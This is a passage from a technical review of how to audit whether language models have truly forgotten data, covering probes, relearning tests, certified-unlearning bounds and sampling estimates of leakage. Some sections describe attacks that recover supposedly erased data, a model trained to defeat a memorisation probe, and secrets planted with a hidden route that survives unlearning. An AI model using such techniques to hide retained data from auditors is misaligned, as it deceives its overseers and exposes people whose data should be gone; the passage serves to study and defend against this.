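Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, do report bits. Their label Y is again whether a text belongs to the forget set. They compare the hidden states of the original model, B, with those of the unlearned model, U, and split what the two contain about Y into four parts:

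I(Y; B, U) = unique to B + unique to U + shared + synergy

The part unique to B is "unlearned knowledge", which the original model had and the unlearned model lacks. The shared part is "residual knowledge", which remains after unlearning. Synergy is the information that only the two models together reveal, like the two published sums that together reveal Alice's number. Neither score includes synergy, so neither measures what an attacker gains from holding both versions.

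These definitions alone don't determine the four parts, so one part needs its own formula. Goel and colleagues train two probes to predict Y, one from B and one from U, and require both to make the same prediction for each text. Residual knowledge is the entropy of Y minus the average log loss of the two probes. The probes are logistic regressions, so they use only a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state.

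The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU are in bits.

| Method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

A retrained model scored 0.002 bits of residual knowledge, close to zero, as it should be. Residual knowledge also predicted the success of later fine-tuning attacks, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 across three model families, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership test.

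Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to all the information about Y in the original model's hidden states. The original model is the same in every row of the table, so the sums in the last column should be equal, but they range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. Small differences between methods may therefore be estimation error, though the gap between gradient ascent and RMU is too large to dismiss. The estimate of residual knowledge is also a lower bound, so a high value is evidence of a leak, but a low value doesn't rule one out.

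Goel and colleagues use the same probes to decide when a model should decline to answer. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two probes give to "this is in the forget set", the risk score is:

risk = ½ (p₁ + p₂) × (1 − |p₁ − p₂|)

The score is high only when both probabilities are high and close together. Having the RMU model decline high-risk questions raised its forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83. A rule based on the entropy of the model's output raised it only to 0.77, since a model can be confident about material it failed to forget. However, selective refusals can reveal what the developer deleted.

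### Models with a known internal state

A low score on any of these measures could mean that the information is gone or that the probe missed it. Kaleem's study of the 156 invented people, from November 2026, is an attempt to tell which. Besides the 48 people to forget and the 60 to retain, it includes 48 controls whom no model ever learned about. Kaleem built three kinds of reference model:

- The "present" model learned the cities and never went through unlearning.
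- The "absent" models never learned the 48 forgotten people. Kaleem trained three, with different random seeds.
- The "suppressed" models went through NPO with their lower layers frozen. Those layers work exactly as before, so the cities are still encoded there, however well the upper layers hide them.

A test can show that a fact has gone only if it can distinguish a model that suppresses the fact from one that lacks it. Kaleem compared models only after they reached a similar trade-off between forgetting and damage. Accuracy had to be at most 15% on the forgotten people and at least 80% of the original model's on the retained people, with perplexity at most 1.2 times the original model's.

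Each test gives every forgotten person a score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen score from the tested model is higher than one from an absent model. A value of 0.5 means the test doesn't distinguish the two models, and a value near 0 or 1 means it separates them clearly.

Asking the models questions failed this check. On Qwen3, the suppressed models scored 0.52 to 0.55 on the original wording and 0.51 to 0.53 on paraphrases, so they looked as if they had never learned the facts. The table shows the other tests on the same model. The "logit lens" applies the model's own output layer to its middle layers and records the probability of the true city there. The relearning test fine-tunes the model on half of the forgotten people and measures how much accuracy improves on the other half.

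| Test | Suppressed | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, peak in the middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the true city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

All four tests separate the suppressed models from the absent ones, but they give different results for the real unlearning methods. Linear probes found almost nothing after NPO or RMU. They identified the correct city 11% to 17% of the time after NPO and 10% after RMU, compared with 10% for an absent model. But models treated with either method relearned the facts more easily than an absent model did.

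The relearning result is convincing evidence of a leak because the fine-tuning data don't include the people used for testing. Kaleem also gave a model the same kind of training on people it had never learned about, to subtract any general benefit. The remaining benefit must come from the earlier training. Kaleem suggests that the weights may still be close to those of the original model even when a linear probe can no longer find a signal in the hidden states.

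The strength of this evidence varies. The value of 0.82 for RMU is high but comes from a single run, which only just met the limits on damage. The values for NPO are closer to 0.5, though all three runs on Qwen3 and both on GPT-2 (0.61 and 0.69) were above it. Two of the three Qwen3 runs also needed a looser perplexity limit. Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one absent model, so it's unknown how much results vary between absent models. The AUROCs show that forgotten people are distinguishable from people a model never learned about, but they don't measure how many birth cities an attacker would get right.

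The disagreement remains even with the two measures of hidden information. RMU left the least residual knowledge in Goel and colleagues' results, but models treated with it relearned fastest in Kaleem's, and the text-generating probes recovered more after RMU than after competing methods. All three results make sense if RMU mainly removes what a linear probe can detect.

### Answers below the never-taught level

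The test in the last row of Kaleem's table was the only one to flag every unlearned model, on both GPT-2 and Qwen3. It requires no access to the hidden layers, only the probability of the true answer and an absent model (one that never learned the answer) for comparison. The low AUROC values mean that unlearning pushed the probability of the true city well below its level in the absent model.

On Qwen3, absent models typically gave the true city a probability of about 1 in 90,000. RMU lowered this by a further 8 nats and NPO by 23 to 46. Judging by the controls, hardly any of RMU's drop was general damage. The drop was 6.7 nats larger for forgotten people than for controls, a factor of about 800. For NPO, the difference was between 13 and 32 nats, a factor of at least half a million.

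Yang and Yeung found that models which a common test rated as adequately unlearned scored 2.82 nats below the never-taught level. The score is a loss, so a lower value means that the model finds the text easier to predict. These models had kept knowledge that showed up when a fact they were meant to forget was reworded. Kaleem treats the figure as evidence that unlearning pushed models past the never-taught level, but it shows the opposite. Yang and Yeung did find, in a separate result, that gradient ascent and NPO pushed answers past that level.

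Both failures count against a claim that no trace remains, so a developer should test both the original wording and paraphrases for deviations in either direction from the never-taught level. Some deviation is normal. In Yang and Yeung's experiments, retraining the same reference model shifted the loss for most facts by less than 1 nat.

### Information that no one can use

Like min-entropy, mutual information ignores how hard the information is to decode, so it fits hidden layers poorly. If unlearning scrambled the birth cities with a cipher that no real attacker could break, the mutual information would stay at 3.58 bits.

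The problem is worse for language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts lead to different hidden states and gives a method for recovering the exact prompt from them. Whether a text is on the list to be forgotten depends only on the text, so a hidden state that identifies the text contains all the information about whether it is on the list. This holds for the original model, an unlearned one and a retrained one. In a test with equal numbers of forgotten and other texts, the exact residual knowledge would be 1 bit for every model, and the exact unlearned knowledge would be zero. If image classifiers preserved their inputs in the same way, the IDI would be zero divided by zero.

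Goel and colleagues' figure of 0.002 bits for a retrained model therefore measures how much information a logistic regression can extract. It is not strictly an estimate of the mutual information, but it is more useful to a developer.

Researchers who study grammar in language models debated this question years earlier. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) used the data-processing inequality to show that a model's hidden states contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. It also called for a formal definition of "ease of extraction". *Conditional probing* (2021) concluded that probes shouldn't aim to estimate mutual information at all.

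### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed such a definition. It limits the attacker to a chosen family V of decoders, such as all linear probes. For a secret S and an observation R:

H_V(S|R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(S|R) over all decoders f in V

I_V(R → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|R)

H_V(S) is the same quantity for decoders that don't see the observation. Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible decoder, but an unbreakable cipher leaves almost no usable information if V contains only decoders an attacker could realistically run.

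Suppose a hidden state has two switches, each on or off at random, and a record was in the training data exactly when the switches match. Neither switch alone gives any information about whether the record was there. A linear probe can't test whether the switches match, so it extracts 0 bits, while a decoder that can compare them extracts the full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this more generally: a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

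If a later layer compared the switches and stored the result, a linear probe on that layer would recover the full bit too. Computation can create usable information, so the data-processing inequality doesn't hold for it. A low probe score in a middle layer therefore doesn't guarantee that later layers or the output won't reveal the information.

The family also has to include obvious variations on each decoder. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish passages that a model had memorised from paraphrases, then tested it on passages that the probe had never seen. When they trained a model to defeat the probe, the probe's accuracy could fall far below chance. Reversing the probe's answers makes it accurate again, so an auditor who took the low accuracy for erasure would be mistaken. An attacker can similarly use the fact that a model never gives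 a particular answer. Rupa and Andy recommend reporting the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is higher, and comparing it with results for shuffled labels.

In a small model that had memorised one sentence, Rupa and Andy's probe still scored 100% after each of five published unlearning methods. This does not necessarily contradict Kaleem's finding that linear probes detect almost nothing after NPO or RMU, because Rupa and Andy's probe detects whether the model has memorised a passage, whereas Kaleem's is meant to identify a city. Part of Rupa and Andy's signal also has nothing to do with memory, since the probe's average advantage on memorised passages was 0.19 in an untrained network, compared with 0.32 in the trained one.

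Usable information lets a developer report such results more honestly, as long as the report names the family of decoders. Others can test a claim such as "at most 0.1 bits for any linear probe on any layer." Adding more powerful decoders can only raise the figure, if every family includes the option of ignoring the observation. For a claim about guessing, the developer can limit the decoders in the same way and report the highest success rate among them.

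### Retraining on the forgotten material

Probes on hidden states don't account for an attacker who changes the weights. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent lowered a model's score on the forget set from 78.9 to 0. Rewording the questions, adding examples to the prompt, using a jailbreak and storing the weights at lower precision all left the score at or near 0, but fine-tuning brought it back to 78.2.

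To cover this attack, a developer would treat the weights as the observation and include fine-tuning among the decoders. If an attacker fine-tunes on the forgotten answers, fast relearning shows that a trace remains, but the attacker already had the answers. Kaleem's test avoids this by holding back half of the forgotten people from the fine-tuning data.

When the developer wants to remove a skill instead of a secret, the speed of relearning is itself the concern. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used entropy maximisation to remove Korean from small models that had learned English and Korean, and multiplication and division from small models that had learned all four arithmetic operations. In the arithmetic model, accuracy on the forgotten operations fell from 87% to about 1%. But when fine-tuned on the forgotten material, the models regained these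 skills much faster than a model that had never been trained on them could learn them.

The constrained flattening method from Entesari and colleagues has a similar weakness. *BLADE* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on TOFU's forget set for one pass and found that both this method and its own performed worse afterward.

Lee and colleagues also trained the original models to copy the outputs of a model that had never learned the skill, until the outputs matched almost perfectly. The copies still relearned the skill quickly. This result shows, in real models, a gap that the data-processing inequality allows, where very different weights produce nearly identical outputs.

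The same inequality suggests a defence. Lee and colleagues trained a new, randomly initialised network to imitate only the outputs of an unlearned model, a process called distillation. The new network has no access to that model's weights, so it can't inherit anything its outputs didn't reveal. It relearned the skill much more slowly than the unlearned model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never learned it.

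Distillation takes far more computing than ordinary unlearning. A less demanding version adds noise to the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. On the small models, it matched the protection of full retraining with 60% to 80% of the computing. On a larger model, with much less training data, it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by about 5%.

Distillation also passes on whatever the outputs reveal, including an answer that the unlearned model ranks suspiciously low. The new network can learn from the prompts as well as the old model's replies. Lee and colleagues included Korean text among the prompts, which is reasonable when the goal is to remove a skill, but a developer who wants to remove someone's private record would have to keep that record out of the prompts.

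## Turning a provable unlearning guarantee into a limit on guessing

Even if a probe finds no trace of a birth city, a better probe might. To limit every possible attacker, a developer needs a proof about the procedure that produced the weights. Some unlearning methods have such a proof, with two numbers, ε and δ, that a developer can convert into the highest success rate an attacker can achieve with m guesses.

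### Differential privacy and certified unlearning

Like the criterion for exact unlearning, differential privacy concerns the probabilities of all the models that training could produce. It is a property of a training procedure, A, under which adding or removing one record barely changes how likely any outcome is. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set T of possible models:

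Pr[A(D) in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) in T] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome is more than about 1.1 times as likely with the record as without it. With ε = 3, the factor is about 20. The allowance δ has to be tiny, because a procedure that published the record in one run out of 100 and ignored it in the others would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

Certified unlearning uses the same kind of inequality for a different comparison. Write U for the unlearned model and R for the retrained model:

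Pr[U in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R in T] + δ

Pr[R in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U in T] + δ

Certified unlearning doesn't require the original training to be private. Brimhall and colleagues point out that it therefore needs less noise during training than differential privacy does, which leaves the original model more accurate. If the training was differentially private, *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* calls certification trivial, because the original model already satisfies the definition.

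The developer could then ignore a deletion request and still meet the guarantee, which is why Xu and colleagues insist that limiting a record's influence is different from carrying out a request to remove it.

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah et al., 2025) uses a slightly looser definition. The reference can be any procedure without access to the forget set, such as applying the unlearning steps to a model never trained on that set. For a limit on guessing, this works as well as retraining, since neither reference contains anything about the secret beyond what the retained data reveal.

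The randomness has to come from training or unlearning, not from the model's replies. The Lisbon model's replies are random, but its probabilities reveal the city. An unlearning procedure that always produced such a model would therefore fail the definition for every ε, unless δ was close to 1.

### From ε to a success rate

In August 2026, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, proved a limit on guessing for differentially private training. The argument compares the released model with one that never had the secret:

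1. Hold the secret and the rest of the data fixed. The attacker studies the released model in any way they like and writes down at most m candidates. "The list contains the secret" is then an event whose probability depends only on the model.
2. By the privacy guarantee, this event is at most e^ε times as likely with the released model as with a model that never had the secret, plus δ.
3. Now average over the possible secrets. A list that the attacker draws up from a model without the secret can't depend on the secret, so it succeeds no more often than the m best guesses from the prior.

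Write κ for the success rate of those m best guesses, which is the baseline. Then:

success ≤ e^ε × κ + δ

Che and colleagues prove this only for differential privacy. The version for certified unlearning extends their theorem and is not a published result, but it needs no new mathematics. The proof uses privacy only at step 2, and the inequality with U on the left provides that step when the released model is the unlearned one and the comparison is with a retrained one. The extension assumes that the certificate holds for every value of the secret, and that the attacker has nothing from the developer except the unlearned model.

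Like any baseline, κ includes whatever the retained data reveal, so it is 60% for the person with the football club in Lisbon.

When e^ε × κ is large, a limit based on the attacker's failures is tighter. By the inequality with R on the left, failure can't become much rarer than it is with a retrained model:

success ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − κ − δ)

Both limits hold, so the developer can use the lower one. The table gives the lower limit for three secrets, with all values equally likely and δ = 0.

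| ε | One of 12 cities, 1 guess | Four-digit PIN, 100 guesses | Six-digit number, 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (retraining) | 8.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 9.2% | 1.1% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 22.7% | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| 3 | 95.4% | 20.1% | 0.20% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

The sample budget k doesn't appear in either formula. The guarantee covers the weights, so the same limit applies whether someone samples a million replies, probes every layer or fine-tunes the model.

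An unlearning procedure can reach the 95.4% limit for the twelve cities. Suppose the procedure produces a model that always gives the same answer, which is the true city with probability 95.4% and each other city with probability 0.4%. Suppose retraining also produces a model with one fixed answer, but each city is equally likely to be that answer. The true city is then 11 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, and each wrong city is one-twentieth as likely, so the procedure meets the definition with ε = 3. Che and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that nobody can tighten the limit without knowing more about the procedure.

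A promise about birth cities requires a far smaller ε. To keep the chance that a single guess is correct below 10%, ε must be at most 0.18. An ε of 0.012 would keep the attacker's gain below 0.1 percentage points. To make the same promise using mutual information, the developer would have to limit it to 0.000002 nats.

With δ = 0, the certificate also limits maximal leakage, the measure from Issa and colleagues. Given the retained data, the maximal leakage is at most ε × log₂ e bits, or 4.33 bits for ε = 3, so the factor of 20 also applies to anything else the attacker might want to infer from the secret. The certificate also limits rare disclosures, which an average can hide. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) shows that, for two forget sets with the same retained data, the probabilities of any outcome differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε). Seeing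 any released model can therefore multiply the probability of a candidate by at most that factor. For ε = 3 the factor is 403, which would raise the probability of a particular six-digit number from one in a million to about one in 2,500.

Some newer certificates replace ε and δ with a curve. In *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, the curve gives the lowest possible miss rate at each false-alarm rate for an observer trying to tell the unlearned model from a retrained one.

 

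If f is that curve, the limit on guessing is 1 − f(κ), the general form that Che and colleagues prove for training. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) and *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) both use the Gaussian version, in which telling the models apart must be at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres μ apart. With μ = 1, an attacker could pick the right one of the twelve cities at most 35% of the time, and find a six-digit number within 100 guesses at most 0.33% of the time.

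### How much entropy the secret needs

A developer often knows the risk they can accept and wants to know which secrets a given ε protects. Che and colleagues answer this with min-entropy. Since m guesses succeed at most m times as often as the best single guess, κ is at most m × 2^(−H∞). Putting this into the limit with δ = 0 shows that the attacker's success stays at or below a chosen risk τ if the secret's prior min-entropy satisfies:

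H∞ ≥ ε × log₂ e + log₂ (m/τ)

The secret needs 1.44 more bits for each unit of ε and one more bit for each doubling of the number of guesses, m. For ε = 3, m = 100 and τ = 1%, it needs 4.3 + 13.3 = 17.6 bits. A random six-digit number has enough, at 19.9 bits, but a random four-digit PIN has only 13.3. The PIN would fall short for any ε above zero, because 100 blind guesses already find it 1% of the time.

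A weak certificate can still protect a long random text. A text with 100 bits of min-entropy passes the same test at ε = 60, which would be useless for a birth city. Ordinary prose is harder to judge because its min-entropy depends on the probability of its most likely wording.

For risks of up to one half, the condition is exact when all candidates are equally likely, meaning that below the threshold some private procedure exceeds the risk. With an uneven prior, the condition is still safe but can be too strict, so a developer who can calculate κ should use κ instead. If δ isn't zero, the developer has to subtract it from τ first.

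Copies of a record affect the two guarantees differently. Differential privacy usually covers one record at a time, so if a secret appears in four records, the developer has to count ε four times. For ε = 3, the requirement rises to 30.6 bits, which the six-digit number does not meet. Certified unlearning covers the whole forget set at once, as Sarmasarkar and colleagues stress, so the developer counts ε only once for four copies, provided all four are in the forget set. A copy the developer missed belongs to the retained data and raises the baseline.

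The threshold also matters for tests that try to recover an invented secret planted in the training data. In one experiment with ε = 1, Che and colleagues recovered a secret with 2.5 bits of min-entropy 41% of the time within four guesses. That rate was within the guarantee's limit of 76%, and four blind guesses would have succeeded 35.5% of the time. They recovered a secret with 10 bits of min-entropy only 1% of the time.

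The same pattern appeared with Pythia-410M, a small language model fine-tuned with differential privacy at ε = 4. For one guess and a risk of 10%, the threshold is 9.1 bits. Guessing without the model reproduced 32.1% of the planted secrets below the threshold and none of the 39 above it. The private model leaked none of the secrets in either group. The formula describes the worst case, and real training can leak much less.

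### Membership without the text, and the text without membership

A certificate limits every kind of inference, but most developers have only tests, and each test covers only one kind. Che and colleagues prove that two common kinds of test can give completely conflicting results. One measures how much better a model predicts a text because it trained on it, which is the usual evidence that the text was in the training data. The other measures whether an attacker can extract the text.

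They first construct a model that has clearly memorised a text but hides it among decoys. In an example with a four-token text and a vocabulary of 16, the model gives a probability of 25% to the true token at each position and 25% to each of three random decoys. Without training on the text, it would give the true token 6.25% on average, so a membership test has a strong signal. But the model assigns equal probability to 4⁴ = 256 texts, and nothing in the weights distinguishes the real one. An attacker with 16 guesses succeeds 6.25% of the time. If all 65,536 possible texts were equally likely beforehand, the min-entropy has fallen from 16 bits to 8, so the model does leak, though not enough to reveal the text.

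This is what flattening would achieve if it worked perfectly at every position. It is also fragile, because if the true token were always slightly more likely than its decoys, the attacker could recover the text by picking the most likely token at each of the four positions. When the researchers trained a small network on data with this structure, the true token was the most likely at two of the four positions, by a factor of at most 1.3, and the full text ranked 26th of 256. On Pythia-410M, a membership test identified the memorised text perfectly, while 16 guesses recovered it in one case out of 16. That agrees with the theory, but 16 cases are too few to exclude a success rate as high as 30%. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such decoys when the data don't already contain them.

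In the opposite construction, a model predicts the text no better than if it had never seen it. It therefore passes every audit based on that measure, but someone who knows another way to query it can recover the full text.

Che and colleagues tested what this means for unlearning on two larger models, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They planted one secret in the ordinary way and another with a hidden route to it, then ran unlearning until a standard check no longer detected either. After NPO, recovery of the ordinary secret fell from 92% to 2% on Pythia and from 83% to 12% on Qwen, but recovery by the hidden route was still 81% on Pythia and 100% on Qwen. Gradient ascent combined with training on retained text left hidden-route recovery at 100% on both models and damaged their general predictions much more than NPO did.

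The hidden route requires someone who controls the training run, so these results are evidence about a dishonest or compromised developer more than about a careless one. The planted secrets were also less well hidden in trained models than the theory allows. An audit that compares a model with others trained for the purpose detected them at every length tested.

The unlearning also failed for a reason that has little to do with the method. The developer had requested the deletion of only one document, and the documents behind the hidden route stayed in the retained data. A model retrained without the one document would have leaked the secret too. A certificate with ε = 0 could therefore be valid for that deletion while anyone with the right question could still get the text. The certificate would mean that the model has no trace of the deleted data, but not that the secret can't be obtained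 from the model. Che and colleagues likewise distinguish deleting a record from erasing its content.

They conclude that a claim of forgetting has no definite meaning without a named measure. Stopping extraction has no effect on the model with decoys, since an attacker couldn't extract from it anyway, and the model with the hidden route is unaffected by making the text harder to predict.

A certificate with a given ε can protect one secret well and be useless for another. At ε = 3, an attacker has at most a 0.2% chance of finding a forgotten six-digit number in 100 guesses. But if the attacker only wants to know whether the number was ever in the training data, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the same certificate allows them to be right up to 95.3% of the time.

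### Few certificates for large language models

Ren and colleagues sorted unlearning research by the kind of guarantee it offers. They counted 98 papers on approximate methods without a certificate and 25 on methods with one. Most techniques for large language models have no certificate.

Of the 25 methods, 14 need a convex loss, meaning roughly that any minimum training reaches is the lowest one. Logistic regression satisfies this, but neural networks don't. If a developer uses such a method on a neural network, the proof behind its certificate doesn't apply. Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran one on an image classifier and found that its true ε was at least 142.5, which would give almost no protection.

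Noise is the other obstacle. The simplest recipe, which *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) sets out, starts from a proof that the unlearned weights lie within a distance Δ of the retrained ones. The developer then adds bell-shaped noise to every weight, with standard deviation:

σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation σ of 4.8 times Δ. In a model with a billion weights, the combined noise moves the model about 150,000 times as far as the gap Δ it is meant to hide.

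Koloskova and colleagues instead spread the noise over many steps. Their method shrinks the original weights if they exceed a set size, then fine-tunes on the retained data, limiting the size of each step and adding a little noise to it. None of these steps uses the forget set, so each one can only make it harder to tell where the process started. With a suitable learning rate, the noise per step falls as the number of steps grows. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the loss, so it applies to neural networks. The title of a later paper, *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), suggests that accuracy is still a concern.

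For language models, *DP2Unlearning* (2025) starts with differentially private training, and unlearning later takes about half the compute of retraining. This only helps developers who plan ahead. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* notes that developers can't add differential privacy to a model they have already deployed, and that the noise it requires makes large models less useful.

### Earlier copies and later releases

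The limit on guessing assumes that the attacker has no earlier version of the model. An attacker who had one could defeat even retraining, which has an ε of 0. Brimhall and colleagues consider an attacker who does have the original model. They show that using differential privacy to meet their standard would leave a model no more useful than an untrained one, even when the attacker can only query the models.

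A developer who handles deletion requests every month releases a series of models. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* extends the certificate to the whole series, so that the released models together are hard to distinguish from the series that exact retraining would have produced. The certificate therefore accounts for small leaks that add up across releases. But the early models in the retrained series were trained on data that included the secret, because the person had not yet asked for deletion. The κ in the formula then has to be the attacker's success rate against the retrained series, which could be close to 100%.

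The certificate also covers only the model's weights. Xu and colleagues list other places where a deployed system can keep a record, including search indexes, caches and the stored memories of AI agents. An assistant built on a model with ε = 0.01 will still name the right birth city if it can look up the forgotten person in an old index.

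## Estimating leakage from a limited number of tests

Few language models come with a certificate, so most claims of forgetting rest on tests. A successful attack is strong evidence for a lower limit on leakage. If an attacker names the right birth city for 30 of the 48 forgotten people, the model leaks at least that much. But a claim of forgetting needs an upper limit that also holds for attacks nobody has tried.

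*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies this asymmetry as a computational problem. Anyone can confirm that a prompt leaks by running it. Confirming that no prompt up to a given length leaks is co-NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Tests of certificates are also one-sided. Sarmasarkar and colleagues can establish a lower bound on an algorithm's ε, but not an upper bound.

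### No leaks in 200 replies

Suppose a model is supposed to have forgotten a person's six-digit code, and none of 200 sampled replies contains it. The true leak rate could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate p at which a clean run of 200 would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p = 1.5%

A quick approximation for any clean run of n replies is 3/n. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that a single reply leaks the code at most 1.5% of the time. An attacker who draws 128 replies gets a much weaker guarantee:

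1 − (1 − 0.0149)^128 = 85%

| Replies drawn, none leaking | Limit for one reply | Limit for 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 32% |
| 7,500 | 0.04% | 5% |
| 38,200 | 0.008% | 1% |

The result for 200 replies looks even worse in bits. If the model leaks the code only by printing it, a 1.5% success rate on a million equally likely codes is a min-entropy leakage of 13.9 bits out of 19.9.

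This calculation suits secrets that are hard to guess. If a model had never learned a person's birth city and named a city in each of 200 replies, it would guess the right one about 17 times, so never naming it would be a warning sign.

If the developer tests 48 people with 200 replies each and none of the 9,600 replies leaks, the 1.5% limit holds for all 48 at once, because a model with a higher rate for even one person would pass less than 5% of the time. The pooled replies also limit the average rate to 0.03%, but one person could account for all of the leakage. If some codes do leak and the developer reports separate limits for the people whose codes didn't, a standard correction for 48 comparisons raises each of those limits to 3.4%.

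### Limits with a stated confidence

Scholten and colleagues introduced limits of this kind to unlearning in 2024. When each reply either leaks or doesn't, they use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which reduces to the calculation above when there are no leaks. One leak in 200 replies raises the limit from 1.5% to 2.35%.

For graded scores, such as word overlap with the true answer, they limit the probability that a reply scores above a threshold x:

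Pr(score > x) ≤ observed share above x + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

Here α is the allowed chance of error, so 95% confidence means α = 0.05. The limit holds for every threshold at once, which makes it looser than a limit for one threshold. With 1,024 replies, it can't go below 3.8%, even if no reply scored above x. A developer who fixes one threshold in advance can use the yes/no version and get a limit of 0.3% from the same replies. Scholten and colleagues also give limits for the average score and its standard deviation.

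They applied the yes/no bound to the Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten everything, but the upper limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions. This doesn't mean that the model leaked those answers more than 10% of the time, because the upper limit also depends on how many replies the researchers drew. With fewer than 29 replies, it would exceed 10% even for a question that never leaked.

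All these limits apply only to the prompts the developer tested, as Scholten and colleagues acknowledge. Feng and Stiller measured how much this matters by planting secrets in models and running every prompt in a set of 4,096. In 30 combinations of secret and model, at least one prompt leaked the secret under greedy decoding. An auditor who picked 256 of the prompts at random would miss every leak in 41% of these combinations, on average. If only one prompt in the set leaked the secret, the auditor would have to run 95% of the set for a 95% chance of finding it.

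Later work has mostly dealt with how much sampling is needed. *Leak@k* estimates leakage for a chosen number of samples, and other methods avoid some of the sampling.

### Reading the probability directly

When the secret is an exact text, the developer can calculate its probability in one pass, as Hayes and colleagues showed. This calculation has no sampling error, whereas sampling would take about 30 million replies without the text to establish that it appears at most once in ten million replies. The calculation also works for Kaleem's birth cities when the prompt ends with "was born in the city of", because each city is a single token.

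The probability that a model outputs a passage exactly can understate leakage if slightly different wordings also count as leaks. Scoring every such wording is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ from it in at most two tokens. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B continued a passage from the book exactly 14.3% of the time, but this continuation and two near-copies together had a probability of 35.8%. In some other cases, the exact text had a probability of zero, while its near-copies had a probability above 85%.

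Reliably estimating a near-copy probability of 0.1% can take about 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead use beam search to find the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For one passage, the sum was 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples. The method can reveal a leak that exact matching misses. But the search can miss near-copies, so the sum is a lower bound, and a low value doesn't support a claim of forgetting.

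Paraphrased facts are harder still, since a reply can reveal a birth city without resembling any particular sentence. For these, the developer can make rare leaks more common during the test and correct for it afterwards. The method is called importance sampling. The developer draws replies from a second model that leaks more often, then weights each leaking reply by how much less likely the tested model was to produce it:

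leak rate = average of (1 if the reply leaks, otherwise 0) × p(reply) / q(reply)

Here p is the tested model's probability for the reply and q is the second model's. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used this method for harmful replies, creating the second model by steering the tested model's internal activations. The method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would include a harmful reply only about 5% of the time.

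For unlearning, the original model is an obvious choice for the second model because it can still give the answers, but it may rarely leak them in the ways the unlearned model does, such as through a hint or a revealing refusal. The estimate would then usually be too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) therefore looks for a second model that makes every version of the failure more likely by similar factors.

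### Estimating bits from samples

The leakage measures differ greatly in how many samples they need. Imagine twelve copies of a model, each taught a different birth city for the same person and then put through unlearning. Suppose every copy now names all twelve cities equally often, so the true leakage is zero. A developer who doesn't know this draws replies from each copy and puts the observed frequencies into the formulas. On average, the results are:

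| Replies per copy | Apparent mutual information | Apparent min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 bits | 0.65 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 bits | 0.08 bits |

Both estimates are too high because chance differences between the copies look like information. The error in mutual information is inversely proportional to the number of replies. Min-entropy leakage uses only the largest count for each reply, which is often the one most inflated by chance, so its error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Maximal leakage equals min-entropy leakage here because the prior is uniform.

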